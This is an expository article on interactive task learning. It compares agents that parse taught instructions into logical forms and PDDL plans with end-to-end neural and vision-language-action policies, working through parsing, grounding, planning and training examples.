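# Logical forms and end-to-end neural policies in agents taught by people

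## What a taught agent is, and the two ways to build one

A taught agent is a robot or computer program that a person instructs, extends and corrects in ordinary language after deployment. It arrives with some abilities, and the user adds the rest by talking to it, often while pointing at things or demonstrating a step. Chai, Cakmak and Sidner describe a household robot, Mia, which can grasp common objects and open containers when it arrives but cannot do many of the jobs its particular family wants until they teach it.

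Interactive task learning is the field that builds such agents. Laird, Mohan and colleagues, in *Characteristics of the Learning Problem in Situated Interactive Task Learning*, work from a definition by Tom Mitchell and others in which an agent improves at a task through a series of exchanges with its world and, "crucially", with other agents in that world. Appelgren and Lascarides (2020), in *Interactive task learning via embodied corrective feedback*, explain why so much teaching has to happen after deployment. Some tasks have too many contingencies for anyone to list beforehand, and some rules change later or look arbitrary from outside. In their example, Amazon wants the label on the left of any package that contains batteries, a rule that a robot would not reach by common sense and so has to be told.

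In *SECURE*, Rubavicius, Fagan and colleagues (2024) built an agent that learns from its user during a household task. The user says "put the two granny smith apples inside the basket". The words "granny smith" are new to the robot, and it cannot tell that kind of apple from a golden delicious. Grounding DINO, the pretrained object detector in their real-world trials, localises fruit very well but still failed on this phrase. The robot can ask for help before it moves, with "show me a granny smith", or it can pick an apple without asking. If it picks the wrong one, the user replies "No. This is a golden delicious".

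That reply implies that the apple in the gripper is a golden delicious and, because the user said "No", that it is not a granny smith. A robot new to both names could not have assumed the second fact. The phrase "the two granny smith apples" in the original instruction also implies that the scene contains exactly two of them.

Similarly, *Conversational Learning*, by Arabshahi, Mazaitis and colleagues, describes LIA, a phone assistant that users can teach. When a user says "tell my project team we will meet at 4pm", LIA cannot interpret the command and asks to be taught. The user then breaks the command into steps that LIA can already carry out. Later the user says "tell my assistant I will be busy at 4", and LIA does it without help. The change that the lesson made inside the agent depends on how its builders connected language to behaviour.

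### The two designs

*Pre-Learning Environment Representations for Data-Efficient Neural Instruction Following* (Gaddy and Klein, 2019) uses the same notation for both designs. Let c be the command, s the state of the world when the person speaks, and s′ the state the person wants. The agent has to learn a mapping M(s, c) → s′.

The older design splits M in two. A semantic parser P maps the command to a logical form, P(c) → l, which is an expression in a formal language that represents the meaning of the sentence and that a machine can execute or reason with. An executor Q, which programmers traditionally write by hand, then applies the logical form to the current state of the world, Q(s, l) → s′. The parser does not need s, because understanding a sentence is separate from executing it. The review article *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers For Natural Language Understanding* gives the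 example of the question "What is the largest prime less than 10?", which one can understand without working out the answer.

In the apple example, the logical form for "the two granny smith apples" is roughly *the_2 x. grannysmith(x)*. *Grannysmith* is a predicate, a symbol for a property or relation that is true or false of objects. The parser finds its predicates in a lexicon, a table that gives each word a grammatical category and a piece of logical form. The agent also needs a grounding, which links *grannysmith* to what the camera measures. A robot's executor usually includes a planner, which needs a planning domain. This is an explicit list of predicates and actions, with the preconditions and effects of each action, and it is usually written in a language called PDDL. Appelgren and Lascarides gave their block-building agent two actions, put(x, y) and unstack(x, y). A lesson in this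 design can add a word to the lexicon, adjust a grounding or add a new condition to the planner's goal.

The newer design drops the formal language. In Gaddy and Klein's version, a language module L turns the command c into a vector a, L(c) → a, and a decoder D turns the state s and the vector into a result s′, D(s, a) → s′. Training sets the parameters of both modules. The vector is a list of numbers and has no lexicon.

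Robot systems of this type usually output actions, and the world then produces s′. Misra, Langford and Artzi (2017), in *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning*, feed their network the instruction, the current camera image, a few earlier images and the previous action. The network outputs the next action, and the loop repeats until it outputs STOP. An end-to-end policy is a single trained network that, like this one, takes an instruction and observations and outputs actions with no symbolic stage in between. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is an end-to-end robot policy built on a pretrained model of images and text. A frozen policy is one whose weights no longer change, so whatever a user tells it can act only as input.

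The interface between the two steps affects what an agent learns from a single example. Because Q is fixed, a logical form has the same meaning in every state, which a learned D does not guarantee. Gaddy and Klein imagine that a network that sees one red block land on an orange block might fit the example with the rule "stack red blocks to the right of blue blocks except for on brown blocks", which no person would think of. They measured the effect in a block-stacking game with only tens of examples to learn from. A plain network predicted the correct result for 17.9% of instructions, compared with 33.8% for an earlier system with human-designed logical forms. Pre-training on block movements without language, along with two further refinements, raised the network's accuracy to 28.5%. These were small networks in a toy world, so the figures are weak evidence about a VLA that contains a large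 pretrained model.

The two designs differ in whether the agent translates a sentence into a formal expression before acting on it. Both can use neural networks. SECURE, for example, parses sentences into logic but grounds its predicates in vectors computed from camera images.

### Inspectable, interpretable, audit

That expression is why people expect the first design to be easier to check. Two properties are involved, and the literature often uses the same word for both.

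An agent is inspectable if a person can display its stored knowledge and read it item by item. It is interpretable if a person who reads that knowledge then understands and predicts the agent's behaviour correctly. *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) describes interactive task learning as building "an interpretable representation", and the survey *Bridging Language and Action* (2023) explains "symbolic" as "human-readable". In both cases, the property described is mainly inspectability.

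They can come apart. Appelgren and Lascarides' agent learns building rules from corrections, and one such rule is

∀x. red(x) → ∃y. blue(y) ∧ on(x, y)

or in English, every red block sits on some blue block. Anyone with a little logic can read that. But the agent also had to learn what counts as red from the colour values of blocks it had seen, and a reader who takes *red* in the ordinary sense will mispredict the agent wherever its grounding is off. Plain English does not remove the difficulty. Arabshahi and colleagues discuss a user who tells LIA "whenever it snows at night, wake me up 30 minutes earlier". What the user probably meant was snow heavy enough to slow the traffic, on a working day. A stored rule that matches the user's words exactly will still go off on a snowy Saturday, and the user could read it back and not notice.

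Laird and colleagues also concede that an agent's data structures may be "quite distant" from the way a human represents the task. They want the agent to describe its plans and reasons in language so that the instructor need not "open up" the agent and examine those structures.

An audit is a check of what an agent has learned and what it will do, and the auditor may be someone other than the teacher. Interactive task learning researchers mostly describe audits by the teacher. In *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025), the instructor checks the agent's knowledge by asking it questions. Arabshahi and colleagues go further and say the agent should be able to inspect and explain its knowledge and taught procedures, because the user cannot fix an error without first finding it. Taught knowledge needs correcting when the agent learned something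 false, the world changed or the user had second thoughts. An outside auditor has a harder job than the teacher, since the auditor did not hear the lessons and may not know which questions to ask.

### A short history

Logical forms came first. LUNAR answered questions about moon rocks from a database, and SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for a simulated world of toy blocks, could follow a typed order to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it in the box. Programmers wrote the rules of both systems by hand. According to *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers For Natural Language Understanding*, this made it increasingly hard to extend them beyond their narrow domains.

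Statistical methods revived the approach from the 1990s on. In the 2000s, researchers trained semantic parsers on sentences paired with logical forms, and later on sentences paired only with the right answer, so the parser had to infer the logical form. By 2013, Yoav Artzi and Luke Zettlemoyer were training parsers for navigation instructions. Researchers developed interactive agents during the same period. Rosie, a robot from John Laird's group, dates from 2012. It can learn over forty simple games and puzzles, and when it encounters a new word, it starts a conversation to find out what it means. LIA followed in 2016.

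Around the same time, neural networks began to handle every step from instruction to behaviour. Misra and colleagues' 2017 system is one example, and Artzi, who helped build it, had previously worked on semantic parsing. From 2023, robotics groups built policies on top of models pretrained on images and text, creating vision-language-action models (VLAs). *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenVLA, NVIDIA's GR00T and Physical Intelligence's π0 among recent VLAs.

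Meanwhile, researchers began adding language models to the older design. In *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks*, Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2022) built an agent for a simulated office robot that combined a person's instructions with responses from GPT-3. A later system, VAL, uses language models to turn conversation into procedures that the user can edit. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a vision-language model looks around and writes down the initial state, and a search procedure then plans under explicit PDDL rules. Other researchers start with a VLA and add explicit task structure. In *NS-VLA*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) parse the instruction into a plan of simple steps and condition the policy on the active step. In *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation*, Chavan, Shi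 and colleagues (2026) pair VLA control with an explicit graph of the task.

### What each side wants

Laird argues that a teacher's time is valuable, so lessons will be few, but a cooperative teacher makes each one accurate and relevant. The agent must therefore "start learning something useful from the very first teaching example" and build on it piece by piece, without going back over everything it learned before. Explicit knowledge suits that requirement because a concept taught for Tic-Tac-Toe, such as "three in a row", is available for the next game.

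Mitchell, a co-author of *Conversational Learning*, has a more political reason. The paper estimates that less than 1% of people can program new capabilities into their phones or computers, and conversational teaching could extend that ability to nearly everyone. Alex Lascarides and her co-authors at Edinburgh care most about inference. Once a parser has turned a sentence into logic, the agent can learn from everything the sentence entails, as with the "No" and the "two" in the apple example. They hypothesize that the agent will then need fewer lessons.

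Matthias Scheutz, who runs a robotics laboratory at Tufts University, combines fast learning with an architecture open to inspection. In *Spoken Instruction-Based One-Shot Object and Action*, he, Krause and colleagues taught robots new objects and actions from single spoken instructions, and the robots could use what they learned immediately. In *Learning Tasks and Missions from Natural Language Instructions in One Shot*, a summary written for his company, Thinking Robots, Scheutz describes the company's own product. He calls its architecture "fully introspectible" and says it needs little training compared with deep neural networks.

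Laird and colleagues acknowledge that relying on explicit knowledge limits Rosie. It understands only a restricted form of English. It doesn't reason about uncertainty in its perception or movements, so both must be accurate, and its designers constrain the surroundings to keep its view of the world stable. It also assumes that every instruction is correct.

Misra, Langford and Artzi object to this kind of preparation. Earlier instruction followers, they write, either assumed that someone would supply a structured description of the environment or chained separately trained language and vision models. They list the benefits of a single model as "not requiring intermediate representations, planning procedures, or training multiple models". Their test world had 20 blocks with company names and 81 possible actions at each step, and a task took 15.4 steps on average. People described the same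 move in very different ways, from "Toyota, right side of SRI" to a full sentence about rows and open spaces. The network had to turn any of these instructions and a raw image into a path around the obstacles, without a handwritten predicate for "right side of". Training, unlike deployment, required the true positions of the blocks to compute the reward, but the network never saw them.

Gaddy and Klein add that an end-to-end network can work where nobody has provided a system of logical forms, and that a learned interface is more flexible than a fixed one. VLA builders extend the argument from one simulated table to robots in general. Duggan, Scheutz and their colleagues, who are critics of these models, say the aim is to let robots "generalize across tasks, environments and morphologies" (body shapes). The builders pursue this through large-scale pre-training on robot demonstrations. A person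 who writes predicates and action rules has to anticipate what the robot will need to represent, and VLA builders are betting that enough data can replace that foresight.

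## From a sentence to a logical form and a plan

An agent that uses logical forms records an intermediate result at every stage, so we can follow a command from words to movement. Suppose a robot faces three blocks. Block b1 is red and block b2 is blue, and both are on the table. Block b3 is dull purple and sits on top of b2. A person says "put the red block on the blue block".

The parser turns the sentence into a logical form, classifiers turn the camera image into a list of facts, and a planner uses both to produce a list of actions. The scene and its numbers are only an illustration, but the methods come from published systems.

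### Parsing

Many semantic parsers use combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), in which words act as functions that take neighbouring phrases as arguments. In *Learning to Map Sentences to Logical Form*, which dates from 2005 but went online later, Zettlemoyer and Collins (2012) trained a CCG parser to translate questions about US geography into logic. This section uses their notation.

In a CCG lexicon, a word's category determines what it can combine with. The basic categories in this example are N (noun), NP (noun phrase), PP (prepositional phrase) and S (sentence). A word of category A/B combines with a B on its right to form an A, and a word of category A\B combines with a B on its left. Each word's piece of logical form is a lambda term, such as λx.block(x), a function that takes an object x and returns true if x is a block.

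| Word | Category | Lambda term |
|---|---|---|
| put | (S/PP)/NP | λx.λy.on(x, y) |
| the | NP/N | λf.ι(f) |
| red | N/N | λf.λx.red(x) ∧ f(x) |
| blue | N/N | λf.λx.blue(x) ∧ f(x) |
| block | N | λx.block(x) |
| on | PP/NP | λx.x |

*Put* takes a noun phrase for the thing to move and then a prepositional phrase for the destination. Its lambda term describes the state the speaker wants, on(x, y), and leaves the choice of movements to the planner. *On* passes its noun phrase along unchanged, because *put* already supplies the relation. The operator ι (iota) in the entry for *the* returns the one object that fits a description. If no object fits, or more than one does, the result is a presupposition error.

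Two rules of application do the combining:

A/B : f  followed by  B : g  gives  A : f(g)

B : g  followed by  A\B : f  gives  A : f(g)

The example sentence needs only the first rule.

1. *red* + *block* gives N : λx.red(x) ∧ block(x)
2. *the* + *red block* gives NP : ι(λx.red(x) ∧ block(x))
3. The same two steps for *the blue block* give NP : ι(λx.blue(x) ∧ block(x))
4. *on* + *the blue block* gives PP : ι(λx.blue(x) ∧ block(x))
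5. *put* + *the red block* gives S/PP : λy.on(ι(λx.red(x) ∧ block(x)), y)
6. *put the red block* + *on the blue block* gives S : on(ι(λx.red(x) ∧ block(x)), ι(λx.blue(x) ∧ block(x)))

The last line is the logical form. It describes a state in which the one red block is on the one blue block.

A realistic lexicon has several entries for many words. *On* needs a second entry, (N\N)/NP : λy.λf.λx.f(x) ∧ on(x, y), for phrases like "the cup on the table". Suppose training has also produced a doubtful second entry for *put*, S/NP : λx.onTable(x), which takes one noun phrase and means "set this down on the table". The sentence now has another reading, in which the robot should take the red block that is already on the blue block and set it on the table.

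Training generates bad entries. Zettlemoyer and Collins gave their learner sentences and logical forms without indicating which words matched which symbols. The learner first paired every string of words in a sentence with every category it could build from the logical form. This produced an average of 393.8 entries per geography question, including one in which "borders" meant Idaho. Pruning reduced the average to 5.1.

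To choose between readings, the parser gives each parse t of the sentence s a score, θ·φ(t, s). The vector φ(t, s) counts how often the parse uses each lexicon entry, and θ holds a learned weight for each entry. The score is therefore the sum of the weights of the entries in the parse. Let the intended entries for *put* and *on* have weights 0.8 and 0.4, and let the alternative entries have weights −0.5 and 0.2. All parses share the other words, which cancel out. The intended parse scores 1.2 and the alternative scores −0.3. A standard formula converts scores into probabilities:

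P(t | s) = exp(θ·φ(t, s)) / Σ exp(θ·φ(t′, s)), where the sum runs over all parses t′ of s.

The alternative reading has two parses, since *red* can combine with *block* before or after "on the blue block" does, and both produce an equivalent logical form. The intended parse gets 3.32 / (3.32 + 0.74 + 0.74), or 0.69, and the other two get about 0.15 each, so the parser picks the intended one. Zettlemoyer and Collins first add up the probabilities of all parses that produce the same logical form, which gives 0.69 against 0.31 here and leads to the same choice.

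The parser learns its weights from examples. *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers For Natural Language Understanding* describes a case in which the current model gives four parses of a training sentence probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, and only the middle two produce the right answer. Rescaling those two to sum to 1 gives target probabilities of 0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and the learner adjusts the weights to move the model's probabilities towards them. This also raises the probability of a parse that reaches the right answer through the wrong logical form, so a bad entry can survive training.

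The number of possible parses can grow exponentially with sentence length. Parsers therefore build parses up from short spans of words and usually keep only the highest-scoring candidates for each span, a method called beam search. Beam search works well in practice but can discard the best parse early.

A parser can also use the scene to choose among readings, though it doesn't have to. Here, no red block is on the blue block, so the alternative reading refers to nothing. *A Survey on Semantic Parsing* (2018) describes a navigation parser by Artzi and Zettlemoyer that uses its surroundings this way, by executing logical forms in the current state while it parses.

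### Grounding

The logical form contains the predicates *red* and *blue*, but a camera supplies only colour values. Appelgren and Lascarides connect the predicates to these values with a separate yes-or-no classifier for each colour word. A single classifier that chose one colour per block would not work, because a block can be both red and maroon and the agent cannot know in advance how many colours the teacher will mention.

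If F(x) stands for the red, green and blue values of block x, Bayes' rule gives

P(red(x) | F(x)) = P(F(x) | red(x)) P(red(x)) / [P(F(x) | red(x)) P(red(x)) + P(F(x) | ¬red(x)) P(¬red(x))]

Appelgren and Lascarides set the prior P(red(x)) to 0.5, so it cancels out. They treat P(F(x) | ¬red(x)) as constant, on the assumption that things that aren't red can have any colour with equal likelihood. For P(F(x) | red(x)) they place a small bell curve κ around the colour of each stored example xᵢ and take a weighted average:

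P(F(x) | red(x)) = Σ wᵢ κ(F(x) − F(xᵢ)) / Σ wᵢ

The weight wᵢ reflects the probability that example i was red. A block whose colour is close to many examples with high weights gets a high value. If that value is 24 times the constant, the probability of red is 24/25, or 0.96.

| Block | Red, green, blue values | P(red) | P(blue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | 205, 40, 45 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| b2 | 35, 60, 200 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
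| b3 | 150, 45, 95 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

The agent writes a colour into the initial state if its probability exceeds 0.5. Together with the positions of the blocks, this gives:

block(b1), block(b2), block(b3), red(b1), blue(b2), onTable(b1), onTable(b2), on(b3, b2), clear(b1), clear(b3)

*Clear* means that nothing is on top of the block. Any fact missing from the list counts as false, so b3 is neither red nor blue. The agent can now work out which blocks the two descriptions in the logical form refer to. The only red block is b1 and the only blue block is b2, so the goal is on(b1, b2).

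The list does not include the probabilities. A block with a 0.51 chance of being red would have the same entry as b1, and the planner would treat both as certain.

Thomason, Padmakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Grounded Natural Language Understanding through Human-Robot Dialog*, built an office robot that keeps its uncertainty for longer. A command has up to five roles: the action, the object, the recipient, the starting place and the destination. For each role r, the robot stores a probability B(r, a) for every candidate a, and each new utterance x changes it:

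B(r, a) ← (1 − ρ) B(r, a) + ρ Bₓ(r, a)

Bₓ is the estimate from the new utterance alone, and ρ is 0.5 for an answer to a clarifying question. If a can had a 0.2 probability of being the right object and the user's answer alone suggests 0.9, the new probability is 0.55. The robot asks about whatever remains unclear and starts work only after the user has confirmed every role. This takes up the user's time. Before training, the robot asked an average of 22.3 questions in the conversations that correctly identified a relocation task, which meant moving an object from one room to another.

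Colour is also easy to ground. Thomason and colleagues' robot had to learn words like *rattling*, which describe properties a camera cannot detect, so it dropped, pressed and lifted objects beforehand and recorded sound and force. More recent systems can skip word-by-word classifiers. In *SYMBOLIZER* (2026), a vision-language model fills in the initial state and the goal, and a conventional planner produces the plan.

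### Planning

Most planning domains follow the rules of STRIPS, a planning formalism from 1971. The two actions in this example look like this in PDDL:

```
(:action put
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (onTable ?x) (clear ?x) (clear ?y)
                     (not (= ?x ?y)))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y)
               (not (onTable ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))

(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
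  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x))
  :effect (and (onTable ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (on ?x ?y))))
```

A question mark indicates a variable. The line with the equals sign is easy to forget, and without it the planner could put a block on itself.

Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability*, give the formal rule. A state s is the set of facts that are true. The agent can apply an action a if s contains all of its preconditions, and the next state is

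res(s, a) = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

The action removes the facts in its delete list, Del(a), then adds the facts in its add list, Add(a), and leaves all other facts unchanged.

The goal in the problem file is (:goal (on b1 b2)). Only put(b1, b2) adds that fact. It requires clear(b2), which is false because b3 is in the way. In this scene only unstack(b3, b2) can make it true, and the preconditions of unstack(b3, b2) already hold. The plan is therefore:

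1. unstack(b3, b2). This deletes on(b3, b2) and adds onTable(b3) and clear(b2).
2. put(b1, b2). This deletes onTable(b1) and clear(b2) and adds on(b1, b2), which is the goal.

The person never mentioned b3. The first step comes entirely from the action descriptions. Getting such unstated steps is the main practical benefit of translating a command into a goal instead of a fixed movement. The same sentence would produce a longer plan if b2 were at the bottom of a tall tower.

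This derivation works backwards from the goal. Planners such as Fast Downward, which *UniDomain* (2025) names as a standard tool, search using heuristics that estimate how far a state is from the goal. *PDDL-ART* (2026) defines the planner's output as a valid plan if one exists and a report of failure otherwise. In a valid plan, each action's preconditions hold when it is executed, and the final state satisfies the goal.

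The guarantee applies only to the problem as the files describe it, so the plan is still valid if the files list the wrong block as red. It also covers only the stated goal. The example sets no condition on where b3 ends up, so a plan that left it somewhere inconvenient would be equally valid.

Planning can take a lot of computation. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (2026) restates a 1994 result by Tom Bylander, who proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in general. A computer can solve such a problem using memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, but no known algorithm always finishes in polynomial time. Restricting the actions often doesn't help. The problem remains PSPACE-complete even if every action has a single effect and at most two preconditions.

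Three blocks can form 13 different arrangements of towers on a table, and ten blocks can form almost 59 million. Finding a plan to rearrange them is still easy, because the robot can take every tower apart and build the new ones from the bottom up, but finding the shortest plan is hard. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) points out that practical planners succeed in many domains despite the general result, and reports Bylander's explanation that they exploit the structure of each domain.

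Planning is also harder for a robot in a cluttered room because more objects allow more possible actions. Three blocks allow six versions of put(x, y), while 100 objects allow 9,900. The robot also has to check whether its arm can perform the promising ones. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Long-Horizon Task Planning Under Complex Logical Constraints* (2026) says that a better search order does not remove this limit, and argues for reducing the set of objects before planning starts.

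### Where the process fails

Each stage can fail in ways that the system can detect by itself and in ways that it can't.

| Problem | The system can detect it if... | It passes silently if... |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown word | the lexicon has no entry, so there is no parse | the parser guesses a similar word and the guess is wrong |
| Ambiguous sentence | the parser keeps several readings and compares them | the parser passes on only the top reading, and it is the wrong one |
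| Missing predicate | the goal uses a symbol that the domain does not declare | the domain leaves out something that matters and that nobody mentioned |
| Wrong colour | no block counts as red, or two do | exactly one block counts as red, and it is the wrong one |
| Wrong action model | the planner finds no plan, or the camera shows that an effect is missing | the plan is valid on paper and nobody checks the result |

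On geography questions, 96.25% of the logical forms that Zettlemoyer and Collins's parser produced were entirely correct, but it produced a correct one for only 79.29% of all questions. These figures imply that the parser failed openly, by returning nothing, on about 18% of questions and silently, by returning a wrong logical form, on about 3%. These were database questions, so the ratio may be different for a robot.

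Some open failures have causes other than unknown words. During development, the learner could not parse "Through which states does the Mississippi run", because no lexicon entry allowed *run* to combine with *through* at the front of the sentence. An agent that gets no parse at least has a clear reason to ask for help, as LIA does. Thomason and colleagues' parser instead compares an unknown word with known ones and can treat *grab* like *take*. This avoids a question when the guess is right, and because the robot confirms each role, the user has a chance to catch a wrong guess.

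Ambiguity can stay hidden for much longer. In Appelgren and Lascarides' experiments, "put red blocks on blue blocks" can mean that every red block must be on a blue block, or it can mean

∀y. blue(y) → ∃x. red(x) ∧ on(x, y)

which requires every blue block to have a red block on it. With two blue blocks and one red one, the robot can satisfy only the first reading. But if there are as many red blocks as blue ones, both readings require the same thing, since only one block fits directly on top of another. An agent that has stored the wrong reading would build every such tower correctly and make its first mistake when the numbers changed.

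A missing predicate is easy to detect when a sentence refers to it. If someone asks for the heavy block and the domain has no predicate *heavy*, the planner rejects the file because the symbol is undefined. Requests outside what a system can represent are common. In *CraftAssist Instruction Parsing*, Srinet, Jernite and colleagues (2020) collected commands for a Minecraft assistant, and about 14% asked for an action that their grammar did not cover. The proportion was the same among people who had first read a description of what the assistant could do. The dataset labels these commands separately, so a parser can learn to recognise them. A label doesn't help when the user never mentions what the domain is missing. If the paint on b2 is wet, the user assumes that the robot will take this into account, but the planner can't do so without a predicate for wet paint.

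The purple block shows how a colour error can pass unnoticed. Suppose the light changes, and the probability of red falls to 0.45 for b1 and rises to 0.55 for b3. The scene still contains exactly one "red" block, so the word *the* causes no error. The goal becomes on(b3, b2), which is already true, so the planner returns an empty plan and the robot reports success without moving. If both blocks had scored above 0.5, "the red block" would have caused an error, and the robot could have asked which one the person meant.

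A misjudged colour can make planning impossible, for example when every red block must be on a blue block and the agent counts more red blocks than blue ones. Appelgren and Lascarides' agent then flips colour judgements, preferring changes that keep the state probable and make a plan more likely. It searches up to 20 candidate states, then falls back on a plan that ignores colour. This works well in their setting because the teacher watches every move and objects to mistakes. Without a teacher, the agent would respond to an error it had noticed by making one that nobody would catch.

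Action models are the hardest part to check without an outside reference. If the preconditions of put omit (clear ?y), the planner will return the single action put(b1, b2) while b3 is still on top of b2. The file has no syntax errors and the plan is valid under that action model, but the arm will push b1 into b3. In *Addressing the Challenges of Planning Language Generation*, Kagitha, Zhu and Zhang (2025) forced one language model to obey the grammar of PDDL when it wrote the domain. Its files for a blocks problem had no syntax errors, but 98% of them had errors of meaning. They could count those errors only because they had a correct reference domain and a program that checked each plan against it.

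A robot in someone's kitchen has no reference domain, but it can still compare the predicted effects of each action with what its camera shows afterwards, and stop if they differ. This depends on the camera having a clear view. In an example from Kikaj and colleagues, the gripper is outside the picture, so the image after a pick-up may not show whether the robot is holding the block.

### Who writes the domain

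An expert usually writes the action models by hand, which Kikaj and colleagues describe as costly, error-prone and difficult to scale. Even the two actions above, which fit on half a page, contain two conditions whose omission would cause nonsense or a collision. The author of each new kind of action has to anticipate every circumstance in which it should not happen.

The language side also takes work, and how much depends on the range of commands. For Thomason and colleagues' three office tasks, one experimenter wrote the initial lexicon and 44 annotated parses in about two hours, after dropping commands that would have introduced rare predicates. Srinet and colleagues wanted to cover thousands of freely worded commands, so they collected more than 20,000 annotations by sending each of 6,775 commands to three annotators. The annotators answered multiple-choice questions, so they did not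 have to know the grammar. At least two annotators agreed on the logical form for 6,693 commands, but all three agreed on only 2,872, or 42%, so people who understand a command may still disagree about its logical form.

Several groups now build systems that learn the domain from demonstrations. Lorang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting*, start with short demonstrations of single skills, such as moving a block. A person names each skill and compares pictures to indicate which situations are the same. From this, the system builds a graph with situations as points and skills as arrows between them. A logic solver then searches for the simplest set of predicates and actions that would produce exactly that graph, and writes them as a PDDL domain. Separate neural networks learn the movements for each action.

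In simulation, this system learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle from a few demonstrations, and five were enough for some success on the basic version. End-to-end networks trained on 500 complete solutions never solved it. The system's remaining failures all occurred because a movement did not have its expected effect, such as when a block slipped, and not because of the planning. The method assumes that the graph is complete and free of errors, though Lorang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the solver still works with some gaps and noise. They had not yet tried the system on a real robot.

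Kikaj and colleagues learn only the action model, from images and a record of the actions taken, when some images are missing or uninformative. Someone must still supply the names of the predicates and actions and a full description of the final state. The learner then classifies each predicate as a precondition that stays true, a fact that the action adds, a precondition that the action deletes, or irrelevant. Even without colours, put(x, y) has six facts to classify for two blocks: onTable and clear for each block, and on in both directions. With four possible roles for each fact, there are 4⁶, or 4,096, possible action models. In tests on six planning domains, the method recovered every relevant role when the images showed everything. When parts of the scene were hidden, it recovered those roles more consistently than an earlier method, ROSAME-I, but the comparison across all candidate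 roles was mixed.

Learned domains reduce the expert's work, but a taught agent also has to connect them to words. Lorang and colleagues' solver derives its predicates from the shape of the graph, without a lexicon. A predicate it uses for the Towers of Hanoi may match what a person would call "on top of", or nothing that has a name. Before a user can tell such a robot to "put the red block on the blue block", someone has to link *on*, *red* and *blue* to the solver's symbols.

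## From a sentence to actions inside one neural network

A neural policy can follow the same command, "put the red block on the blue block", without a lexicon, a list of facts or a planning domain. The usual notation is π(a | o, ℓ), the probability that the policy chooses action a given observation o and instruction ℓ. The observation consists of camera images and, on a real robot, usually its joint positions.

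In the earlier example, a planner derived the step of moving the purple block b3 off b2. A policy has no action descriptions to derive this step from, so it will move b3 first only if training has made that action likely in similar scenes.

There are two main ways to train a policy. In imitation learning, people supply demonstrations, often by steering the robot themselves, and the learner adjusts the network's weights θ to make the demonstrated actions more probable. It minimises

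L(θ) = −Σ log π(dₜ | oₜ, ℓ; θ)

where dₜ is the demonstrator's action at step t. If the network gives that action a probability of 0.2, the step adds 1.61 to the loss. At 0.9 it adds only 0.11.

In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions and a program scores them with a reward R. Training moves the weights θ in the direction R ∇ log π(a | o, ℓ; θ), which makes an action more likely after a positive reward and less likely after a negative one.

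### The first neural instruction followers

In *Listen, Attend, and Walk*, Mei, Bansal and Walter (2015) used imitation to train an agent to follow directions through virtual hallways. Researchers had mostly approached this task with semantic parsers. A typical instruction is "Go forward two segments to the end of the hall". Many of the instructions contain spelling mistakes, and some confuse left with right.

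Their network has three parts. An encoder reads the sentence in both directions and computes a vector hⱼ for each word, which also reflects the words around it. Before each action, an aligner gives every word a weight αₜⱼ. The weights sum to 1, and the aligner uses them to compute an average:

zₜ = Σⱼ αₜⱼ (xⱼ ; hⱼ)

Here xⱼ identifies the word itself, and the semicolon joins the two vectors end to end. Including xⱼ makes it easier to match a word like "easel" to an easel in view. The aligner recomputes the weights at every step, so the emphasis can shift from "forward" to "left" as the agent reaches a corner. A decoder then combines zₜ with the agent's surroundings and a memory of earlier steps, and outputs a probability for each possible action.

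The network trained on only about 2,000 single-sentence examples, with no parser and no starting lexicon, yet it achieved the best results published until then on the single-sentence task. Its input already listed the visible floor patterns, paintings and furniture in each direction, so it didn't have to recognise them in images.

Misra and colleagues removed that help and gave their Blocks agent raw images. Its 81 actions are four directions for each of 20 blocks, plus STOP. One network processes the instruction and averages its internal states into a single vector, and another turns the images into a second vector. A final network combines both vectors with the previous action and outputs one set of probabilities for the block and another for the direction. The probability of moving the Toyota block west is the probability of choosing that block multiplied by the probability of choosing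 west.

Imitation alone was not enough for this task. Demonstrations cover only states along a correct path, so one wrong move can put the agent in a state unlike those in its training data, where another mistake is more likely. With about 15 steps per task, such errors accumulate. Misra and colleagues therefore trained the agent first by imitation and then with rewards. The agent received 1 for choosing STOP at the goal, −1 for choosing it anywhere else or attempting a blocked move, and a small penalty for any other move.

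An untrained agent would almost never reach the goal by chance and receive the positive reward. Misra and colleagues added a reward for each move that reduced the distance to the goal, and another for copying the demonstrator's action in a similar state. On development tasks, the average final error fell from 4.65 block widths with imitation alone to 3.60. An agent that never moved would have an average error of 5.95. Many of the remaining errors occurred because the agent often got close to the goal but didn't stop, and 55.2% of its runs used all 40 permitted steps. Each demonstration contains only one STOP, so the network had few examples of stopping to learn from.

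### Inside a vision-language-action model

These early agents had to learn all their English from at most about 12,000 instructions. A VLA starts from a vision-language model, called the backbone, that was pretrained on images and text from the web. The backbone produces text one token (a word, part of a word or a number) at a time.

In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) also turned robot movements into tokens. They put the command into a question about what action the robot should take, and trained the model to answer with a string of numbers. The numbers specify how far to move and rotate the gripper, how far to open it and whether to end the task. They kept web data in the training mix with the robot data because this helped the policy generalise. When the robot is running, the software lets the model choose only tokens that represent valid actions.

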